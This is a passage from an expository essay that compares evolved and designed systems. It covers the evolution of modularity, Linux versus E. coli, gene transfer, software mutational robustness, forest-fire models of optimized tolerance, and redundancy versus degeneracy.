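Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, asked whether populations with this kind of history could also adapt to goals they had never encountered. The researchers evolved logic circuits and RNA, a chain molecule that folds on itself. The first RNA goal was a clover-leaf shape with three closed loops called hairpins, and related goals replaced one hairpin with an open loop.

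Within a few thousand generations, populations appeared that could adapt to a switch of goal almost at once, often in a single generation. One or two mutations were usually enough to open a whole hairpin or change about half of a circuit's outputs. Populations that had evolved under only one goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

The populations with changing goals also adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-problems, and to some goals in which one sub-problem was new. They adapted to randomly chosen goals as slowly as the other populations did, or more slowly. Their structure had come to match the regularities of their past environments, and it helped only when the next environment shared them.

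Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of this remedy. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, note that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and that several studies failed to find it in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a model in which evolving gene networks faced alternating targets in a contest between hosts and parasites. No combination of settings increased modularity, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. That model differed from the successful ones in several ways, so its result limits how far the finding generalises but does not refute it.

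Modules may also fail to evolve even when they would be useful. Clune, Beckmann and colleagues (2010) tested HyperNEAT, a method that evolves compact rules for wiring neural networks, on problems where modules seemed likely to help. No modules evolved, even with two techniques meant to encourage them. Performance improved when the researchers imposed modules by hand, so better solutions existed that the search had not found.

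### A cost on connections

Another remedy keeps the goal fixed and penalizes connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks to classify images of eight black or white pixels. Certain patterns counted as objects on the left half of the image, and slightly different ones counted on the right. For each of the 256 possible images, the network had to report whether both halves contained an object.

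One set of runs selected networks only for correct answers. The other also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Correct answers mattered more, so the program counted this cost only 25% of the time. Each set had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. In separate runs, the researchers took networks that had reached a perfect score and changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse.

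| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The connection cost improved the networks' answers even though it was an extra demand. Clune and colleagues searched for the best networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at many levels of modularity, but those with the lowest connection cost were highly modular. Selecting for low cost moved the population away from the tangled, high-cost networks where many of the other runs got stuck. Low-cost networks also have fewer connections to get right, and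 a mutation in one module is less likely to disturb another.

The effect survived several checks. It appeared when cost was simply the number of connections, and when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs. It did not appear when they replaced cost with a random number, or when they made mutations that delete connections ten times as common as mutations that add them. On a task that cannot be split into left and right halves, connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the divisible task. Some of the modularity is therefore a by-product of sparse wiring and does not match any division in the problem.

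This result is consistent with the earlier calculation with two inputs and two outputs, where a penalty led to a tangled solution, because the two penalized different things. The calculation penalized the square of each connection's strength, which favours many weak connections over a few strong ones. A penalty on each connection, or on its length, favours having few connections. If the calculation had penalized the number of connections, the penalty would have been two for the modular solution and four for the tangled one.

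Another research group found the same effect when evolving the layout of computer chips. Ellefsen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiment, extended it to networks that learn during their lifetimes. Their simulated animals had to learn which summer foods were poisonous, then do the same for a different set of winter foods, and still remember the summer foods when summer returned. Neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new skill overwrites the connections that held an old one. Networks that evolved with a connection cost were more modular, learned the foods faster and forgot less.

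It is uncertain which of these pressures has shaped living things. Bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, as the theory of changing goals predicts. But it is unclear how many natural environments change by recombining the same sub-problems, or whether they do so often enough to produce modularity. There is good evidence that natural selection has shortened the wiring of brains and the paths of blood vessels. For gene networks, Clune and colleagues can only suggest possible drawbacks of extra connections, such as the limited room on the DNA for regulatory proteins to attach. In their simulations, the two pressures together produced more modularity than either alone.

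Jurvetson's description of an evolved system as a single block with no usable divisions fits much artificial evolution, but not all evolved systems. Selecting for the right answer to one fixed question tends to produce systems with tangled parts, but selection under other conditions can produce modules that match the structure of the problem, without an engineer choosing their boundaries.

### Linux and *E. coli*

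The makers of designed systems, by contrast, usually begin with clear divisions between parts, which reuse can then blur. In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010), Koon-Kiu Yan of Yale University and colleagues compared Linux with *E. coli*, the bacterium in which Alon found his network motifs.

Researchers represented Linux by its *call graph*, a map with an arrow from each function (a named piece of code that does one job) to the functions it calls. For *E. coli*, they used the map of which genes regulate which others. They then sorted the nodes of both networks into three levels, which Zimmer (2010), in *Linux Versus E. coli*, calls master regulators, middle managers and workhorses. Master regulators control other nodes and are not controlled by any, middle managers control some nodes and are controlled by others, and workhorses are only controlled.

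The *E. coli* and Linux networks are both hierarchies. According to Zimmer, master regulators and middle managers make up less than 5% of the genes in *E. coli* and over 80% of the functions in Linux. The remainder are workhorses. Most workhorses in *E. coli* are controlled by one gene or a handful, while the many controllers in Linux all call on the same small set of workhorses, which makes its modules overlap. If a module is everything a master regulator sets in motion, about four in five Linux modules overlap with others, compared with 5% in *E. coli*.

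Programmers reuse functions because it saves work. If ten programs need to sort a list, programmers can write and correct one shared sorting routine instead of ten separate ones. Because all ten programs use the shared routine, people are also likely to find its errors sooner.

When programs share a part, an error in it can break all of them at once. Suppose ten programs each need a sorting routine, and any such routine has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. The expected number of broken programs is 0.1 whether they share one routine or use separate ones. With separate routines, there is a chance of nearly 10% that at least one program breaks but practically no chance that all ten do, whereas a shared routine brings a 1% chance of losing all ten. In March 2016, for example, a programmer withdrew left-pad, 11 lines of code that pad text to a given length, from the public library for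 JavaScript. Thousands of projects that depended on it, most of them indirectly, could no longer be built until the library's operators restored it a few hours later.

Cells do less of this kind of sharing. In Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows*, Yan explains that an operating system sending data to a printer and to a monitor will probably use some of the same code for both, while an organism building two cell components might use a separate set of proteins for each. He calls the organism's approach inefficient, and his colleague Mark Gerstein adds that it has more redundancy.

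Evolution reuses parts largely by copying them, as in the gene duplication that Jacob described. Programmers do the equivalent when they paste a piece of code into a new program and edit it there. When programs call a shared function instead, there is only one copy, and it has to work for all of them.

The oldest genes in the *E. coli* network are mostly workhorses and have changed little, while programmers have heavily rewritten Linux's old functions. Yan and colleagues found that the most widely used functions in Linux changed rapidly, whereas mutation and selection tightly constrain the most connected parts of the gene network. A programmer who changes a shared function can find the code that calls it and update that code at the same time, but a mutation in a widely used gene affects everything that depends on it, with no accompanying repairs.

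The study compares one operating system with one bacterium, which is too small a sample to show what design and evolution produce in general. Linux is also a doubtful example of pure design, since it developed through years of trial and error. Evolved systems may vary a good deal too. Zimmer points out that a typical human gene has many switches, so a full map of human gene regulation might look more like Linux.

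A more serious problem is that the arrows mean different things. An arrow in a call graph means that one function uses another, while an arrow in a gene network means that one gene switches another on or off. Ribosomes assemble every protein in *E. coli*, so they are among the most heavily reused parts in the cell. The regulatory map shows which genes control ribosome production but leaves out the thousands of proteins that depend on ribosomes. Some of the difference in reuse may therefore come from the choice of maps.

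The comparison also did not measure how often either system fails. Zimmer writes that overlapping modules make Linux prone to crashing and that *E. coli* is far more rugged. This is a reasonable inference from the two structures, but testing it would require damaging both systems in comparable ways.

### Reuse without more overlap: the Debian study

A later study, *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020), found that more reuse in a designed system need not mean less modularity. It examined Debian, an operating system that combines Linux with thousands of separately maintained software packages. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela mapped which packages need which others in each of Debian's first 14 stable releases, up to June 2019. The first release had 486 packages, and the number then grew exponentially.

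Reuse increased over time. In the earliest releases, about 80% of packages were not needed by any other package, and this share fell steadily. The average package went from needing about 1.5 others to about 4.75. Yet modularity (Q) also rose, from 0.5 to about 0.7 over the last six releases. The real network became increasingly more modular than networks in which the researchers shuffled the links at random but kept the number of links at each package the same. Villegas and colleagues suggest that packages mostly reuse others from within their own module, but they did not test this directly.

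They also simulated failures by removing a random package and every package that depended on it, directly or indirectly, then recording the fraction of the system lost. The average fraction fell over successive releases, but part of this fall probably reflects growth, since losing 100 packages would remove a fifth of the first release but only a tiny share of a release with tens of thousands.

Large cascades of failures became relatively more common even as the average share of the system at risk fell. In the first release, a cascade ten times as large as another was about 100 times as rare. In the last release, it was only about 35 times as rare.

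The same researchers analysed gene networks from four bacteria and yeast and found modularity (Q) between 0.55 and 0.8, a range that includes the later releases of Debian. On this measure, a designed system and an evolved one can be about equally modular. The hierarchies still differed as in the Yale study, with more than 85% of genes controlling no others.

The two studies of Linux software are compatible. Yan and colleagues looked at functions inside one program, where calling a distant function takes almost no effort. Villegas and colleagues looked at packages. Separate teams maintain these and list what each one requires. Villegas and colleagues also defined modules by density of links, rather than by chains of command as Yan and colleagues did. The organisation of the work probably matters too, since a team that depends on another team's package has to keep up with every change to it.

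### Moving parts between evolved systems

Bacteria routinely move sub-systems from one evolved system to another, contrary to Jurvetson's further claim that nobody can. In *horizontal gene transfer*, a bacterium acquires genes from a source other than its parent, such as a cell in direct contact with it, a virus, or loose DNA. Genes for antibiotic resistance have spread between species this way, often several at a time on a single ring of DNA.

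Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* describes how Sergei Maslov and Tin Yau Pang compared this gene-sharing with the installation of software. They looked at how common each metabolic gene was among 500 species of bacteria, and how common each of 200,000 Linux packages was on more than two million computers. In both cases, the parts that many others depended on were the most common. The number of parts that all the others needed was about the square root of the total, or about 100 in a system of 10,000. Maslov attributes the similarity to both systems being open, with components that can be installed independently.

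The transfer of resistance genes between bacteria is strong evidence against Jurvetson's argument that reuse requires understanding. It happens without any understanding, because a transferred gene needs only to work in its new cell. People have also moved genes without knowing everything about them. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated a mouse eye-development gene in the legs and wings of fruit flies, and extra fly eyes grew there. The mouse gene evidently switched on the fly's own machinery for building an eye, so the experimenters did not have to know how that machinery worked.

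Gene transfer has limits, though, which depend on how a gene's product interacts with others. In 1999 Jain, Rivera and Lake proposed that genes whose products work closely with many others, such as the machinery that reads DNA and makes proteins, transfer less often than genes for self-contained tasks like digesting a nutrient. In 2007 Sorek, Zhu and colleagues examined attempts to move 246,045 genes from 79 microbes into *E. coli* and identified a minority that consistently failed, often because their products were toxic to the new host. Biologists studying transfers in nature find only the ones that succeeded, and an unknown number of others failed.

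Living things also have the advantage of a shared genetic code, which nearly all of them inherited from a common ancestor, so a cell can usually translate a foreign gene. Systems that evolved separately may not share any such standard. Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on one particular chip, is close to what Jurvetson had in mind.

### Standard biological parts

If genes can move between organisms, engineers might hope to catalogue them and build with them as electronics engineers do with standard components. Tom Knight of MIT proposed such a scheme in 2003. His BioBricks are pieces of DNA with standard ends, so the same laboratory procedure can join any two. Students and researchers have since contributed thousands of them to a shared registry.

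The standard ends guarantee that the pieces fit together physically, but not that a part will behave the same way in different settings. In 2010 the journalist Roberta Kwok reported in *Nature* that nobody had properly characterised many of the parts in the registry, and that even well-studied ones could act differently in another cell type or under other laboratory conditions. One reason is that neighbouring DNA can change how the cell reads a part. Another is that all the parts compete for the cell's limited supply of ribosomes, so a new part can slow down others that it has no direct connection to.

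Bioengineers have made progress by reducing these hidden connections. In 2013 Mutalik, Guimaraes and colleagues redesigned the junctions between the DNA that controls a gene and the gene itself. With their standard junctions, the output of an arbitrary gene in *E. coli* came within a factor of two of the intended relative level about 93% of the time. This was a large improvement for biology, but if ten genes each had an independent 93% chance of meeting that loose target, all ten would meet it only about half the time.

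In 2016 Nielsen, Der and colleagues presented Cello, software that turns a description of a logic circuit into a DNA sequence. It uses a library of genetic switches that the team had insulated from their surroundings. The team built 60 circuits for *E. coli* exactly as Cello specified, with up to 55 parts each, and did not adjust them afterwards. Forty-five worked correctly for every combination of inputs, and 92% of the outputs across all 60 circuits were as predicted.

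The switches used proteins that evolved in bacteria, so engineers can predictably reuse evolved parts in new designs. But the engineers first had to block the influences that a circuit diagram leaves out, as designers of digital electronics do. That took years of measurement and redesign, though they did not need to fully understand how each protein or the surrounding cell works.

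## Brittleness and robustness

Jurvetson claims that designed systems break easily while evolved ones are robust. Testing this claim requires specifying what might break them, and Whitacre (2009) argues in *Degeneracy* that robustness has no meaning until we specify which function must survive and under what conditions. Here, *robustness* means keeping a stated function under a stated kind of disturbance, and *brittleness* means losing function abruptly under a small or unforeseen disturbance.

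Engineers who measure robustness routinely specify both the system's function and the disturbances it faces. *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* describes a study of a grid of wind power plants. The function was producing power, and the disturbances were uncertain winds and attacks on the links between plants. A grid could handle one disturbance well and the other badly.

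A disturbance to a system may be damage to its own parts, a hazard that its designers planned for or its ancestors evolved under, or an unfamiliar hazard. A system can cope well with one of these and badly with another. In the twentieth century, many programs stored years as two digits. They handled dates correctly for decades, but many would have failed on 1 January 2000 if programmers had not corrected them first.

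### Random damage to programs

Software has a reputation for being brittle because a single wrong character can stop a program from running. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how often random changes to code do harm. They defined a program's *mutational robustness* as the fraction of random changes after which it still compiles and passes all its tests.

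The researchers took 22 programs, ranging from sorting routines of about 30 lines to widely used tools such as the text-search program grep. They deleted pieces of code, copied them to other places, or swapped them in pairs, both in the source code that programmers write and in the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. They made at least 200 variants of each program for each kind of change, with one change per variant. They changed only code that the tests ran, because damage to code that never runs is bound to be harmless, and they counted variants that compiled to the same instructions as one.

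On average, 36.8% of the variants passed every test. The lowest score for any program was 21.2%.

Weak tests could explain this result, because a test suite that checks little will also miss damage. In an extreme case they clearly do. When Schulte and colleagues tested a sorting program only for whether it ran without crashing, its score was 84.8%, compared with less than 30% under proper tests. They therefore compared programs whose tests differed in quality:

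| Programs | Tests | Average robustness | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting routines | Cover all of the code | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| 4 programs from a standard collection for research on testing | Thousands of tests each, covering nearly all of the code | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| 14 programs in everyday use | Cover about 38% of the code on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

Schulte and colleagues consider the differences between these groups fairly small. But the programs with the weakest tests score about 1.5 times as high as the others, so the 27% to 30% for the thoroughly tested programs is a safer estimate.

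The researchers also examined 35 altered versions of one sorting program that had passed its tests, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed between numbers. Ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did unnecessary work. At least 29 of the 35 behaved differently from the original while running. There are many correct ways to write a sorting program, and a random change quite often turns one into another. For example, a program that sorts the left part of a list and then the right part would work just as well if it sorted the right part first.

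### Why errors fade inside a program

Damage can also be harmless because computation discards information. If a program multiplies a value by zero, any error in that value disappears. If it checks whether a number is greater than ten, an error that changes 50 to 51 doesn't affect the result.

In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured this effect in ten programs he had evolved to calculate the Fibonacci sequence. He kept the evolution running for 1,000 generations, long after correct programs usually appear, and the largest program grew to 131,159 parts. For each part of every program, he replaced the value it produced with a random number and ran the program on 20 tests. In nearly ten million trials, 99.7% of the outputs stayed the same. Adding one to each value instead of replacing it gave almost the same result.

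These programs are trees of nested operations. Each operation passes its result to the one above it, and the top one produces the output. An error deep in the tree affects the output only if it survives every level above it. Langdon found that between 72% and 82% of errors survived each level, depending on the program. Because these losses compound, only 1% of errors were left after 14 to 23 levels.

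He also found that multiplication by zero had stopped about a fifth of the small errors that stopped at the same point in every test. Nearly all the others had reached a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default value if the requested position is invalid. An invalid request usually remained invalid after the error, so the function returned the same default. Langdon, Petke and Clark explain in *Dissipative Polynomials* that rounding can also remove errors in numbers with decimal places, because computers store these numbers with limited precision.

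The figure of 99.7% exaggerates how robust a useful program would be. Calculating Fibonacci numbers takes only a few operations, so these programs were mostly padding. In the smallest, which had 771 parts, 7.5% of the disruptions changed the output of at least one test.

Langdon later tested a human-written C program for image processing. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024), he reports that more than 53% of the altered versions compiled and produced identical output. Apart from errors that the program itself detected, almost no change more than 30 nested functions deep affected the output, even if it had altered data or the order of operations. However, changes whose effects faded before reaching the output accounted for only about 10% overall, so many of the harmless changes must have had other explanations.

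In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones tracked more than 43,000 changes through 1.1 million test runs and reached a different conclusion. When a change corrupted a program's internal state, the corruption frequently lasted until the end of the run, but the tests did not always detect it. This is compatible with Langdon's results if most of the code was less deeply nested than his, and an error left in memory at the end of a run may be harmless anyway. But they also found that many changes that passed the tests would have failed if the tests had checked the corrupted data, which is another reason to prefer the lower estimates of mutational robustness.

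Robustness to damage can contribute to brittleness in unforeseen conditions. When errors fade before they reach the output, testers don't see the faults that caused them. Such a fault can stay in the code for years, until someone uses the program under slightly different conditions and the error reaches the output.

### Damage to living things

The biological figures look similar at first. Schulte and colleagues cite estimates that deleting any one of almost 40% of yeast's genes causes no noticeable harm, and that about 30% of mutations are effectively neutral in hominids, the family that includes humans, compared with about 16% in fruit flies.

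These numbers measure different things. A mutation is *effectively neutral* if its effect on reproduction is so small that chance outweighs it. Chance matters more in small populations, and for evolutionary purposes the hominid populations numbered about 10,000, compared with about a million for the flies. A slightly harmful mutation that does the same damage in both could therefore count as neutral in hominids but not in flies. In the software experiments, a change counted as harmless if the program passed a fixed set of tests.

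Experiments that delete genes have the same weakness as software tests that check too little. By 2002, biologists had classified fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,000 genes in *E. coli* as essential, meaning that a cell in a laboratory dies without them. *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) makes a comparison with the Boeing 777, which has 150,000 sub-system modules. Engineers could remove nearly all of these modules without much changing the aircraft's lift, mass or cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but the aircraft needs them to cope with real weather and faults. Similarly, many of the bacterium's other genes probably help it to survive conditions that laboratories don't reproduce.

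Evolutionary search can increase robustness to mutation even if nobody selects for it. Schulte and colleagues started with a small sorting program, made random changes, and kept the versions that still passed its tests. They repeated this until they had 100 programs, each 250 harmless changes away from the original. These programs were more robust than the original because programs that tolerate more changes leave more surviving offspring. Part of the increase came from useless extra code. The increase was small when the researchers did not allow the programs to grow longer than the original.

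They suggest that ordinary software may have become robust in this way over fifty years, with programmers doing both the mutating and the selecting. This is possible, but their results show that it isn't necessary. More than a quarter of random changes were harmless even in short textbook sorting routines, which have had little time to evolve.

Harmless changes can also be useful later. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs. For each program, they made 5,000 altered versions that passed its existing tests, then ran new tests for the bugs. Twelve of the 55 bugs had disappeared from at least one version. Biologists see a similar connection between robustness and *evolvability*, a system's capacity to yield useful new variants when it changes at random. A population that tolerates many mutations can accumulate hidden differences, some of which may help when conditions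 change.

### Firebreaks in an imaginary forest

Systems face external hazards as well as damage to their parts. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and Doyle use a simple model of a forest to show how tuning a system to expected hazards can make it very robust to them and very fragile to others.

The forest is a square grid, and each cell either has a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and some cells are more likely to be hit than others. If that cell has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The *yield* is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark. Planting more trees raises the yield until the larger fires burn more trees, on average, than the planting adds.

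Suppose a forester plants trees at random. At low densities the trees stand in small clumps, and a fire does little damage. In a large forest, when the density reaches about 59%, one clump suddenly stretches from edge to edge, and above that density a single spark can burn much of the forest. A randomly planted forest therefore yields the most at about this density.

Carlson and Doyle improved on this in two ways. The first was to plant trees everywhere except along straight horizontal and vertical firebreaks, and to search for the number and positions of firebreaks that gave the highest yield. The second was a *greedy* method, which started with an empty grid and kept adding one tree wherever it would most increase the expected yield, without planning further ahead. On a 32 by 32 grid, the greedy method reached yields above 0.9, although it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts.

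Both methods produced compact patches of trees with firebreaks between them. The patches were small where sparks were likely and large where sparks were rare. In both layouts, one tree growing in a firebreak could let a fire through to the next patch, and sparks in places that had seemed safe would burn large areas. Such changes didn't affect the random forest, because its layout didn't depend on any forecast, but it had larger fires on average and a lower yield.

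Carlson and Doyle compare the greedy method to natural selection because both are local and incremental. Unlike natural selection, the method starts with the probability of a spark in every cell. Still, it produces a forest that is both robust and fragile without anyone planning the whole, so the fragility does not come from planning.

### How large the patches should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best patch size. In their version, the forest is a continuous area of land, and each metre of firebreak has a fixed cost.

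Let s be the area of a patch and p the probability of a spark per unit of land there. A spark burns the whole patch, so each unit of land adds p × s to the expected loss. The firebreak around the patch has a length proportional to √s. Shared over the area of the patch, this costs k/√s per unit of land, where k is a constant that depends on the cost of firebreaks and the shape of the patch. The total loss per unit of land is

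L = ps + k/√s.

Large patches lose more to fire, and small ones need more firebreak. The loss is lowest where the slope of L is zero:

p − k/(2s^(3/2)) = 0, so s = (k/2p)^(2/3).

The best patch size is therefore proportional to p^(−2/3). At this size, firebreaks take up twice as much land as fires are expected to burn.

Suppose a forest has two equal halves, and sparks are forecast to be eight times as likely in the north as in the south. Since 8^(−2/3) = 1/4, the northern patches should be a quarter the size of the southern ones. Call their sizes s and 4s. If the forecast is right, the north gets 8/9 of the sparks, so the expected loss is (8/9) × s + (1/9) × 4s = 1.33s. If sparks are instead eight times as likely in the south, the expected loss is (1/9) × s + (8/9) × 4s = 3.67s.

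A cautious forester might ignore the forecast and make all the patches equal. For the same total cost of firebreaks, each patch would have an area of 1.78s, and this would also be the loss wherever the spark landed. A compromise is to make the southern patches only twice as large as the northern ones:

| Layout, at equal firebreak cost | Patch sizes (north, south) | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the odds are reversed | Largest fire |
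|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forecast | s, 4s | 1.33s | 3.67s | 4s |
| Compromise | 1.30s, 2.59s | 1.44s | 2.45s | 2.59s |
| Equal patches | 1.78s, 1.78s | 1.78s | 1.78s | 1.78s |

Optimising the layout for the forecast reduces the expected loss by a quarter compared with equal patches, but the loss is about twice that of equal patches if the odds are reversed. Tuning a layout to a forecast is dangerous mainly when the forecast is badly wrong, because the optimised layout still beats equal patches as long as at least 74% of the sparks land in the north, compared with the predicted 89%.

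### Paying to avoid disasters

Newman and colleagues point out that maximising the average yield is risky even if the forecast is exactly right and the firebreaks are perfect. Most fires are small, but the few sparks that land in areas where they are rare burn very large patches. If the sparks follow a bell curve around one point, fires of at least ten times a given size are only about 32 times as rare as fires of at least that size. A forester who expected fire sizes to follow a bell curve would badly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

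They therefore changed the goal so that large losses count disproportionately. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, the outcome is worth (1 − s)^α/α. With α = 1, the planner cares only about the average loss. Lower values of α give more weight to large fires, and with a negative α, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the ordinary optimum had a yield of 0.904, compared with 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5. In this model, a planner can eliminate total losses and make other large fires much rarer by giving up less than 2% of the average yield. Newman and colleagues expect the same layouts to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because their largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. The compromise layout in the example with two halves works in this way, adding 8% to the expected loss but removing a third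 of the loss when the odds are reversed.

Safety may require giving up more yield in other systems, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge. Protection also takes up unusually little land on the grid. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* explains that a line of empty cells stops any fire, even if it is only one cell wide. As the grid becomes finer, the share of land these lines take up shrinks toward zero, so a forester could have almost complete protection while giving up almost no yield, wherever the sparks fell. The trade-off between yield and fragility matters only if protection reduces yield. Very large fires are also much more common in real forests than the model predicts, though Carlson and Doyle never meant it to describe forestry.

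The risk-averse version may count against the view that evolution produces sturdier systems. Newman and colleagues suggest that blind evolution might maximise the average yield, whereas people who dislike disasters would choose a safer layout. A designer can protect against a fire that has never happened. The researchers also suggest that, over a very long time, selection might instead favour safer layouts because they survive rare events. The outcome presumably depends on whether disasters come often enough for selection to act on them.

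### The same trade-off in organisms and machines

Csete and Doyle argue that organisms and advanced machines have come to resemble each other. They share few materials or mechanisms, but both consist of modules connected by standard interfaces, and both depend on many layers of control. In their view, most of this complexity exists to keep the system working in an uncertain environment, but it also brings new weaknesses. Their example is a motorised Lego car with sensors and software that steer it around obstacles. A small programming error could make it steer into them instead, a fault that a simpler toy can't have.

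The mathematical part of their argument concerns *feedback*, in which a system measures its own output and uses the result to correct it. A car's cruise control does this when it measures the speed and adjusts the engine. In the simplest case, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by

S = 1/(1 − F),

where F is the strength of the feedback and is negative when the feedback opposes the disturbance. With F = −9, only a tenth of the disturbance remains. With F = 0.9, the disturbance becomes ten times as large. A system that relies heavily on feedback is therefore in danger if the feedback starts to act in the wrong direction.

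Delays can cause exactly this. Someone adjusting a shower whose water takes a few seconds to respond will often overshoot, first too hot and then too cold. For disturbances that repeat at a frequency ω, S becomes S(ω), and Csete and Doyle give the following law for their feedback system:

∫ log |S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the negative and positive parts must cancel. For example, a controller that halves disturbances over one range of frequencies could double them over another range of the same width, or amplify them by 7% over a range ten times as wide. More complicated controllers can ease this restriction but not remove it. A good controller amplifies disturbances at frequencies where they are small or rare.

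Because this is a theorem about feedback, it applies to evolved controllers as well as designed ones. Csete and Doyle's medical examples show how severe the resulting failures can be. A large animal can lose a single cell without harm, but if the controls on growth fail in one cell, the animal may die of cancer. In primary biliary cirrhosis, immune cells attack the small bile ducts of the liver. Bile acids build up and injure the liver, pressure rises in the surrounding blood vessels, and the spleen traps the platelets that help blood to clot. The damaged liver also makes too little clotting protein, which makes any bleeding worse. Although the initial injury is tiny, almost every organ can eventually fail.

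Other studies have looked for the same pattern in evolved systems. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* describes a model of the ageing immune system, in which cells specialised for past infections gradually replace unspecialised ones. The model becomes more robust to common infections and more fragile to rare ones, even without wear and tear. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) analyses three models of how cells control their division. Their fragile mechanisms included targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials, as one might expect if the drugs work by disrupting a weak point.

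Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found a more general trade-off in a class of mathematical networks whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs. Such a network can't both tolerate changes in its connections and perform tasks such as responding to signals and sending information over long distances as well as possible. This result also holds whether or not the network evolved.

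These studies rely mostly on models, and a model built around a trade-off is likely to show one. But there are also clear cases of evolved systems failing under conditions new to them. Brown tree snakes reached the Pacific island of Guam around 1950 and wiped out most of its native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked only at the temperatures of his laboratory, is a small artificial example.

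Even if Csete and Doyle are right about everything, organisms could still be sturdier than machines in practice. Two systems can obey the same law of feedback while one is vulnerable only to disturbances that never occur and the other to common ones. The convergence thesis implies that evolved systems have serious weaknesses, but we can't infer from it whether those weaknesses matter less in practice than the weaknesses of designed systems.

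### Spare parts and overlapping parts

Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, believes that organisms do have an advantage. *Building Robust Systems* (Sussman, 2007) considers how systems cope with changes in what people need them to do. Programmers usually fit software to one narrow task, so a small change in the task can require a large change in the program. The expert systems of the 1980s, AI programs built from handwritten rules, were notorious for failing outside the situations their rules covered. Sussman thinks this brittleness can be avoided, and cites the Internet, which grew from a small network to a global one, and the text editor Emacs as designed systems that have adapted well.

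He attributes much of the robustness of living things to two features, redundancy and degeneracy. *Redundancy* means having several identical parts, such as the two kidneys, either of which can do the job alone. Biologists use *degeneracy* to mean that different parts or processes can do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. For example, the body can get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, using different chemical machinery to digest each.

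Identical parts can all fail from a single cause, as can programs that share a routine. When the first Ariane 5 rocket was launched in 1996, it carried two identical navigation computers in case one broke down. Both ran code from the earlier Ariane 4, and both shut down when the new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for that code to handle. The rocket was destroyed within a minute of launch. The spare computer would have helped if a component had failed at random, but it couldn't help here because it had the same error.

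Parts that work differently are less likely to fail together. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight, and debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The engines could partly do the hydraulics' job, even though nobody had designed them as a backup.

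According to Whitacre, degeneracy also lets overlapping parts share their spare capacity. Suppose eight workers have to cover four jobs, A, B, C and D, and each worker knows two. In a redundant team, four workers know A and B, and four know C and D. In an overlapping team, two know A and B, two know B and C, two know C and D, and two know D and A. Four people know each job in either team.

One day A needs four workers, B needs two, and C and D need one each. The redundant team can't manage this, because A and B together need six workers and only four know either job. The overlapping team can manage it if everyone who knows A does A, the two who know B and C do B, and the last two take C and D. Only the redundant team can supply four workers each for B and C, but of the 495 ways to spread a demand for up to eight workers over the four jobs, the overlapping team can handle 327 and the redundant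 team 225.

Whitacre reports simulations in which overlap also improved evolvability. The simulations compared two kinds of cell whose proteins had the same functions in total. One kind had groups of identical proteins, while the other had proteins whose functions partly overlapped. Both kinds tolerated mutations, but only the cells with partly overlapping proteins could readily produce new traits. The model is abstract, and Whitacre presents the wider importance of degeneracy as a hypothesis.

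Following the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, Whitacre says that planned systems lack this kind of overlap. Planners give each part one job and remove unnecessary interactions so that they can see what causes what, which also makes designed systems easier to predict. Whitacre's claim is too strong, because designed parts can have uses that their makers did not intend, as the DC-10 shows. Sussman more carefully says that engineers almost never include degeneracy on purpose.

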